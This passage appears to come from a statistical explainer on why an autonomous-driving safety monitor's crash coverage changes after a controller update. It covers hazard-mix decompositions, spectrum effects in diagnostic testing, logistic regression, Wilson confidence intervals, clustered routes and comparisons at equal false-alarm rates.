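Coverage fell by 0.27, with about 0.19 due to the change in hazard mix and 0.08 to lower coverage within each type. Only these two totals have a clear meaning. For instance, the pedestrian term in the first line is positive, even though a larger share of pedestrian crashes lowers overall coverage when the monitor handles them worse than average. The term leaves out the matching drop in the shares of other types, which must occur because the shares add up to one.

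The monitor missed 23 crashes with the old controller and 16 with the new one, so the car is safer. If within-type coverage had stayed the same, the monitor would have missed 13.8 crashes with the new controller. The decline in within-type coverage therefore accounts for 2.2 additional missed crashes over the test distance, which improving the monitor might prevent.

The published results for the five CARLA controllers help little with this calculation because they group crashes only by traffic level. Coverage varies so little between traffic levels for both C2 and C5 that nearly all of the drop from C2 to C5 would count as "within-type", even if the real cause was a change in what the car hit.

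Economists have a related method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which uses regression and can handle continuous quantities such as speed. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) point out in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* that researchers have begun to merge the two names, although the methods coincide only in special cases. They coincide, for example, when the outcome is yes-or-no, such as whether a crash was prevented, and the analysis uses a linear regression on separate hazard types.

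### How the choice of hazard types changes the answer

The split into 0.19 and 0.08 depends on the three hazard types. Suppose the analysts go back to the recordings and divide two of them further:

| Hazard type | Coverage with either controller | Old crashes | New crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall obstacle ahead | 0.95 | 63 | 7 |
| Low obstacle ahead | 0.45 | 7 | 3 |
| Pedestrian more than 20 m away | 0.9 | 10 | 4 |
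| Pedestrian within 20 m | 0.3 | 10 | 8 |
| Side traffic | 0.2 | 10 | 10 |

The totals are the same as before, with 77 of 100 crashes prevented for the old controller and 16 of 32 for the new one. But now within-type coverage has not changed, and the mix explains the entire fall of 0.27. The monitor appeared weaker only because low obstacles and close pedestrians made up a larger share of the cases. The within-type part of a decomposition therefore includes everything the categories fail to capture. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, which applies the Oaxaca–Blinder method to differences between ethnic groups and genders in the UK, notes that its "unexplained" component likewise includes the effect of unobserved factors.

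Dividing the crash types more finely does not solve the problem. If every crash had its own category, the monitor's success rate in each would be either 0% or 100%, and any change in its overall rate would count as a change in mix. Long before that point, many categories would contain crashes from only one controller, so the controllers could not be compared within them.

Categories based on the monitor's own failures are worse. Suppose an analyst labels each crash "detectable" if the monitor prevented it and "undetectable" if it did not. Within-type coverage is then 1 for detectable crashes and 0 for undetectable ones with both controllers, and the share of undetectable hazards rises from 23 to 50 per cent. The analyst concludes that the hazards have become harder to detect, but the result would be the same if the LiDAR had slipped out of alignment between the two tests.

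To avoid this, analysts should define the types by physical features, such as the obstacle's height or the time between its appearance and the impact. They should measure these in the drives without the monitor and fix the boundaries before they look at the monitor's results. Anyone who judges the type from a video should not know whether the monitor prevented the crash. The reference monitor gives another independent way to sort crashes, by whether braking could have prevented them.

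### The spectrum effect in medical testing

Medical researchers have documented a similar problem since 1978, when Ransohoff and Feinstein noticed that a diagnostic test can perform differently in different groups of patients. Sensitivity, the medical name for recall, is the share of ill people whom the test detects. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat it as stable "for all intents and purposes", while noting that it can vary in practice. The multiplication shortcut for safety monitors relies on the same assumption of stability. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) warns that doctors and policymakers often overlook variation in sensitivity.

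*Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* (Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues, 2009) gives an example. Two experienced pathologists examined stomach tissue from patients in Portugal and Mozambique for the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. The researchers used a genetic test to determine who was infected.

| Country | Infected patients | Detected under the microscope | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) |
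|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 104 | 100 | 96.2% (90.4–98.9) |
| Mozambique | 95 | 63 | 66.3% (55.9–75.7) |

The probable reason is that the infections in Mozambique were milder. Among patients who were positive on both tests, 20.6 per cent of those in Mozambique had few bacteria, compared with 5.0 per cent in Portugal. Pathologists can easily overlook a small number of bacteria. The evidence is indirect, because nobody could grade the infections that the pathologists missed. The laboratories also prepared the samples for the genetic test differently. Lunet and colleagues argue that if this made the genetic test miss infections in Mozambique, the microscope's true sensitivity there would be even lower.

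Usher-Smith and colleagues explain why a test's sensitivity often falls as a disease becomes rarer. Many diseases have no sharp boundary. Diabetes, for example, begins at a certain blood sugar level, and measurement errors mostly affect people close to that level. In a population with fewer diabetics, a larger share of them are often borderline cases. They simulated this and found that sensitivity could vary by 30 per cent with the share of people who were ill. But in a review they cite of 23 meta-analyses, only about one in three showed a significant link between how common a disease was and the test's sensitivity or specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative).

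A monitor does not get worse when a new controller leaves it with harder cases, just as the pathologists did not get worse between Portugal and Mozambique. The parallel is weaker for borderline cases, because a borderline crash is not necessarily hard for a monitor. If a car clips a bumper at low speed, light braking might have been enough to prevent it. The medical evidence shows that a detector's sensitivity can change a great deal with the cases it has to detect, but we can't use it to predict whether a controller update will raise or lower coverage.

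### Regression with controller and hazard features

Hazard types force analysts to divide distance or speed into a few bands. Logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of a yes-or-no result depends on several quantities, can use the measured values directly. For each controller crash, let $p$ be the probability that the monitor prevents it, $N$ a number that is 0 for the old controller and 1 for the new one, and $d$ the distance in metres at which the hazard appeared, minus 20:

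$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1N+\beta_2d+\beta_3Nd$$

If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_3$ are both zero, the monitor performs equally well with both controllers at any given distance, and a fall in overall coverage must come from a change in the distances. A negative $\beta_1$ means that the monitor does worse with the new controller when the hazard appears 20 metres away. The interaction term $\beta_3$ allows this gap to change with distance. With invented values of $\beta_0=0.4$, $\beta_1=-0.5$, $\beta_2=0.1$ and $\beta_3=-0.03$, the model gives:

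| Distance at which the hazard appears | Coverage, old controller | Coverage, new controller |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 35% | 31% |
| 20 m | 60% | 48% |
| 40 m | 92% | 79% |

Here the monitor's detection rate has fallen only slightly for close hazards, most of which it already missed, and more for distant ones. That would be a reason to examine how the new controller approaches obstacles that the monitor should have plenty of time to detect.

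*A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) applies this kind of regression to cervical smear tests from 1,781 women. The smear detected 95 per cent of abnormalities in women with human papillomavirus (HPV) and 64 per cent in women without it. Smoking, ethnic origin and education also seemed to affect the accuracy of routine readings, but these effects disappeared once the model included HPV, age and the type of clinic. Similarly, rain might seem to make a monitor miss crashes only because most crashes in rain happened at high speed.

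The study also supports blind labelling. In routine readings, where staff knew each woman's history, sensitivity was 93 per cent in specialist clinics and 70 per cent in ordinary screening. When other pathologists read the same smears without that information, the gap narrowed, with sensitivity at 89 per cent in the clinics and 75 per cent in screening.

Elie and Coste warn that tests for interactions have little statistical power, so a nonsignificant result does not show that an interaction is absent. In their final model, they kept the interaction terms for the factors that mattered, whether or not those terms were significant. Features can also vary together. If the new controller meets every close hazard at high speed, no regression can separate the effect of distance from that of speed. And if the old controller crashed only into distant obstacles and the new one only into close ones,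 a regression can only extrapolate what each would have done at the other's distances.

### Adjusting for something the controller changed

Speed needs particular care because an update can change it. Suppose the monitor's coverage depends only on how fast the car is going when the hazard appears:

| Speed | Coverage with either controller | Old crashes | New crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 0.8 | 80 | 10 |
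| 60 km/h | 0.5 | 20 | 40 |
| Overall coverage | | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The update lowered coverage by 18 percentage points by making the car drive faster. A regression that includes speed will show no difference between the controllers, which could be misread as evidence that the update had no effect on coverage. The same problem arises with the distance to the car in front, the position in the lane and any other feature that depends on how the controller drives.

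It is safer to fit two models. The first includes only features fixed before the controller could influence them, such as the weather or the moment a scripted pedestrian starts to cross. It estimates the update's overall effect in those conditions. The second adds speed and distance to show how much of the effect remains when these are equal. *Decomposing mental health inequities* describes the same reasoning in epidemiology, where researchers add variables step by step and treat the amount by which the difference shrinks as an indirect effect. This assumes that the added variables lie on the path between cause and result. Simulator drives at a fixed entry speed can test this assumption.

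Adjusting for features that nobody can influence may still not make the crashes comparable, because the data contain only crashes. The old controller may crash in ordinary rain, while the new, better one crashes in rain only if a pedestrian also wears dark clothes. A model that includes rain but not clothing will then attribute the added difficulty of dark clothes to the new controller.

### Confidence intervals when few crashes remain

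The safer the new controller is, the fewer crashes it provides for the analysis. In the example with three hazard types, the new controller has only 10 to 12 crashes of each type. The usual confidence interval for a percentage works badly with so few, and it has no width at all if the monitor prevents every crash. The Wilson interval, which Elie and Coste used for their sensitivities, works better. If the monitor prevents a share $\hat p$ of $n$ crashes, and $z=1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence, its limits are:

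$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Hazard type | Prevented, old controller (interval) | Prevented, new controller (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead | 63 of 70 (81–95%) | 8 of 10 (49–94%) |
| Crossing pedestrian | 12 of 20 (39–78%) | 6 of 12 (25–75%) |
| Side traffic | 2 of 10 (6–51%) | 2 of 10 (6–51%) |

If the monitor had stopped the car in front of one more obstacle, coverage for that type would have been 90 per cent, just as before.

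The decomposition is uncertain too. An approximate 95 per cent interval for the overall change in coverage runs from a fall of 0.46 to a fall of 0.08, so the analysts can be fairly sure that coverage fell. But the interval for the within-type part, if the hazard shares are treated as known, runs from a fall of 0.26 to a rise of 0.10, so they can't tell whether within-type coverage changed. With ten times as many crashes of every type and the same percentages, the within-type interval would run from a fall of 0.14 to a fall of 0.02. Recording that many crashes would take ten times as much driving, and the distance needed grows as the controller improves.

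Learning a monitor's alarm threshold from data adds uncertainty. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests such a monitor in CARLA and checks whether the share of dangerous trajectories it flags lies within a 90 per cent interval. The interval accounts for the limited size of the two samples used to set and test the threshold. It assumes that both samples come from the same kind of driving, which a controller update can change. If the share is within the interval before an update and well below it afterwards, the threshold probably doesn't suit the new crashes.

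### Repeated trips are not independent

Crashes on repeated drives of the same route provide less information about the monitor than the same number of crashes on different routes. In the 2022 experiment, each controller drove each route 16 times. Suppose one route passes a thin pole that the monitor cannot detect, and the controller hits it on all 16 drives. Counting these as 16 independent misses would make the estimate of the monitor's performance seem more precise than it is.

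If every route contributes $m$ crashes and the results on the same route have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the coverage estimate grows by this factor:

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 16 crashes per route and a modest correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.5. If all 2,400 drives ended in a crash, they would provide only as much information as 960 independent drives, and the confidence interval would be about 1.6 times as wide.

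Analysts can check how much a conclusion depends on a few unusual routes by using a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many random selections from the data, and looking at how much the results vary. They should draw whole routes rather than single crashes, and keep all of both controllers' drives on each route together. Keeping the drives together can also make the comparison between controllers more precise, because features of a route that affect both equally cancel out.

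### Comparing coverage at equal false alarm rates

A monitor can keep its recall constant by raising more alarms. In the 2021 results, recall was almost the same for C1 and C5, but the false-positive rate doubled. With a threshold for C5 that brought this rate back to 0.29 per cent, the monitor would probably have prevented fewer than 74 per cent of the crashes. The Matthews correlation exaggerated the decline in the monitor's performance, but there may have been a small decline that recall alone doesn't show.

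The 2022 results contain a stronger case. With twice as many vehicles, coverage fell from 0.71 with C1 to 0.60 with C5, even though the false alarm rate doubled from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent. The gap would probably have been larger at equal false alarm rates. Between C2 and C5, the false alarm rate fell slightly, so fewer alarms may explain a small part of the drop in coverage.

To compare the controllers properly, testers can run the monitor at several threshold settings. In this invented example, the old and new controllers use the same three settings:

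| Setting | Old: false alarms per hour | Old: coverage | New: false alarms per hour | New: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about braking | 2 | 0.70 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Medium | 4 | 0.80 | 8 | 0.72 |
| Quick to brake | 8 | 0.86 | 16 | 0.80 |

If the developer installs the new controller and leaves the monitor at its medium setting, coverage falls by 8 percentage points. When the monitor is set to give four false alarms per hour with each controller, coverage falls by 20 points, which reflects how much harder it has become to tell dangerous situations from safe ones. This may still be due to the controller, since one that safely drives closer to parked cars will trigger more false alarms.

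### Patterns in the results

| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Precision and Matthews correlation fall, but coverage and the false alarm rate stay the same | Crashes have become rarer, and the monitor performs as before |
| Coverage falls, but standardised and within-type coverage stay the same | The hazard mix has shifted towards types that the monitor handles badly |
| Within-type coverage falls for broad types but not for narrower, physically defined ones | The remaining hazards within each broad type are harder |
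| Within-type coverage falls even for narrow types, at equal speeds and false alarm rates | The new controller creates hazards in a way the monitor handles worse, or a learned monitor is out of date |
| The difference between controllers disappears after adjustment for speed | The update lowered coverage by changing the car's speed |
| Coverage stays the same, but the false alarm rate rises | The monitor separates danger from safety less well, and extra alarms hide this |
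| The fall disappears when the analysis leaves out a few routes | A local hazard that the same trips met again and again |
| Overall coverage clearly falls, but the intervals for within-type changes include zero | The fall is real, but there are too few crashes to identify the cause |
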